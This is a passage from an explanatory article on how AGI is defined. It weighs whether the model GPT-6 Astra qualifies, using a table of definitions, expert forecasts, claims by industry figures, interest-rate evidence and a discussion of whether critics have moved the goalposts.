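The panel did not think AI needed to meet this definition to change society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least as great as agriculture's. That is well above their median estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by about the same date, although an average and a median aren't strictly comparable.

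| Definition | What AI has to do | Date or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle a wide range of tasks without direct training for them | Reached by 2023 |
| Barnett's weaker milestone | Score very highly on college exams | Median 2025, given in 2023 |
| Ngo's AGI for a given length of task | Beat most experts who have that long, on most cognitive tasks | One second reached by 2023, one hour expected around 2025 |
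| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities (100%) | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not claimed for any system |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Meet several conditions, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Median November 2030 |
| Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Beat the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not reached in the 2025 update |
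| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No date in the charter |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047, from the 2023 survey |
| Expert panel | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Barnett's stronger milestone | Radically transform the human condition | Median 2047, given in 2023 |

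Different people gave these dates in different years, so a stricter definition doesn't always come with a later date. The researchers made their forecast for high-level machine intelligence before the panel made its forecast, and they predicted a slightly earlier date, even though their definition covers every task, including physical ones.

### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Before the announcement, he had called the definition "blurry" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's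 threshold.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and supplied the chips that trained Astra. Huang and Brockman both stood to gain from the claim, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though they may still be right.

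Huang had said much the same in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and said the company would not have to keep that value (Fortune, 2026). Few researchers would accept this test, because building one valuable company may not require most human abilities. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang didn't mention it in September.

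The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on AGI, found that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold. It compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

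Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on which definition in the table is used. It easily meets Barnett's exam standard and is general in Agüera y Arcas's sense. On ARC-AGI-3, it learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the typical successful player. ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". This is consistent with its own definition, which requires a system to learn *any* skill as efficiently as people do, because games alone can't show that.

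Astra clearly fails the expert panel's definition, which requires success in every non-physical occupation. Even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is less certain, because nobody has tested it on a representative sample of valuable work. But AI agents did poorly on companies' internal tasks, so Astra is unlikely to have outperformed people at most valuable work.

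The ten-ability test is harder to apply because no score for Astra is widely known. Its score would depend on what counts as memory. In his Stratechery interview, Brockman called it a detail whether a system stores memories in its parameters or writes notes to itself, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test underlying abilities, not just tasks that a system can complete by compensating for a weakness. A strict examiner might therefore give Astra no credit for memories it keeps only in notes, though people with poor memories also manage well by keeping notes.

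Astra's critics set different standards too. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right, but such a gap would rule out AGI only if the definition requires AI to match people at everything. Johnson raised the more basic objection that the public evidence could not show that Astra was AGI, because the term had no stable definition.

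### Which disagreements are only about the word?

One way to tell whether people disagree only about the definition of AGI is to replace the term with each person's definition and ask whether they still expect different things to happen. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reached the opposite verdict on Astra. The first of its four stages of AGI requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision".

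Halperin and Forrester may disagree about little except the label, since both describe a capable system that needs a person to watch it. Forrester's first stage is hard to reconcile with its general definition of AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains.

Agüera y Arcas and Bach agree that language models can attempt an enormous range of tasks and that the models needed vast amounts of text to learn how. Much of their dispute is about which of these facts should decide whether a system is called generally intelligent. No experiment would settle that, and Sam Altman's description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" is fair for arguments of this kind.

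The AI Futures Project and the expert panel disagree about how fast AI will improve, as well as about how to define AGI. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance that a system will beat 90th-percentile professionals at most of their non-physical tasks by 2039. The AI Futures Project has the harder definition and the earlier date, so the gap would probably widen if both groups used the same definition.

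The panel's question could produce a later date because an AI that met the performance standard might at first cost too much, and the panel might take time to agree that it qualified. But the price of AI falls quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, so the cost limit is unlikely to add a decade. The panel also answered before Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs, and might give earlier dates now.

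Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different expectations about AI research. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up work at one lab. It thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. If such systems quickly produce better ones, an early date for virtually all other tasks follows, unless experiments, computing power or the need for real-world data hold them back. Observations over the next two years can test this, however AGI is defined.

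People also disagree when they are given the same definition. Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey, which closed in January 2025, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the median in the researchers' survey just over a year earlier was 2047. Some of this 17-year difference may come from new models, and some from AI Digest's readers already expecting fast progress.

Halperin suggests looking at interest rates to see whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so an economy about to grow by 10% a year should have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres,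 but remain far below 10%. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi in which long-term US Treasury yields fell, on average, by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

This is evidence about Barnett's stronger milestone, but it is almost no evidence of whether a model has the mental abilities of an educated adult. Investors may also underestimate AI, as most forecasters of test scores did in 2022, in which case rates will rise only after growth is already on its way.

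### Have critics moved the goalposts?

Forrester accuses independent experts of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence whenever AI gets close to it. Its main example is Marcus, who helped write the ten-ability definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester is right that this is a much higher standard than the definition Marcus signed in 2025.

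But Marcus and Brundage published the harder list at the end of 2024, before the ten-ability definition existed, so Marcus did not invent it in response to Astra. He can fairly be criticised for using two standards and citing the one that AI was further from meeting, but he didn't change that standard after seeing the result.

ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with its earlier statements, though it also looks like a retreat at first. When the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the gap between people and AI in learning new games, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", as The Decoder reported. Astra later closed the gap on the test. Failing a test can rule out AGI even if passing it doesn't prove AGI, and ARC Prize had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof.

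The general defence of changing tests is that the old ones turned out to measure less than people thought. Many people once assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Then engineers built programs that could beat every human player but do nothing else, so chess stopped being a useful sign of general ability.

The value of a test depends on how likely a system *without* general intelligence is to pass it. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise the 10% to

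0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

If narrow systems turn out to pass half the time, the same result raises the estimate only to about 17%. Lowering the estimate after learning this is fair, because it corrects a mistake about the test.

This defence is much stronger for chess than for the tests of 2026. A chess program achieves its result without any of the breadth the test was meant to detect. The Astra model that succeeds at unfamiliar games also writes software, proves theorems and fills in tax forms, so nobody can dismiss its success as that of a specialised program. Critics who still think a test is a poor proxy should be able to name the ability it misses. Long-term memory and reliable unsupervised work are good answers, because people named both before Astra's release and can measure them. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that when he used Astra, he found it lacked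 a "creative spark". That objection is harder to test and could persist indefinitely.

AI companies can also change the definition of AGI, by making it easier to meet. OpenAI's charter sets a demanding standard, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but in September its president relied on a personal sense that the threshold was near. Forrester said AGI had arrived a year earlier than anyone had thought remotely possible, although its own 2025 forecast put the first stage between 2026 and 2030.

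Marcus and Brundage agreed in 2024 that an AI system completing at least eight of the ten tasks on their list would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and neither can easily change that threshold now. Their bet runs to the end of 2027. If one system completes eight tasks by then and Marcus still says it shows no sign of generality, it will be fair to accuse him of changing his standard.
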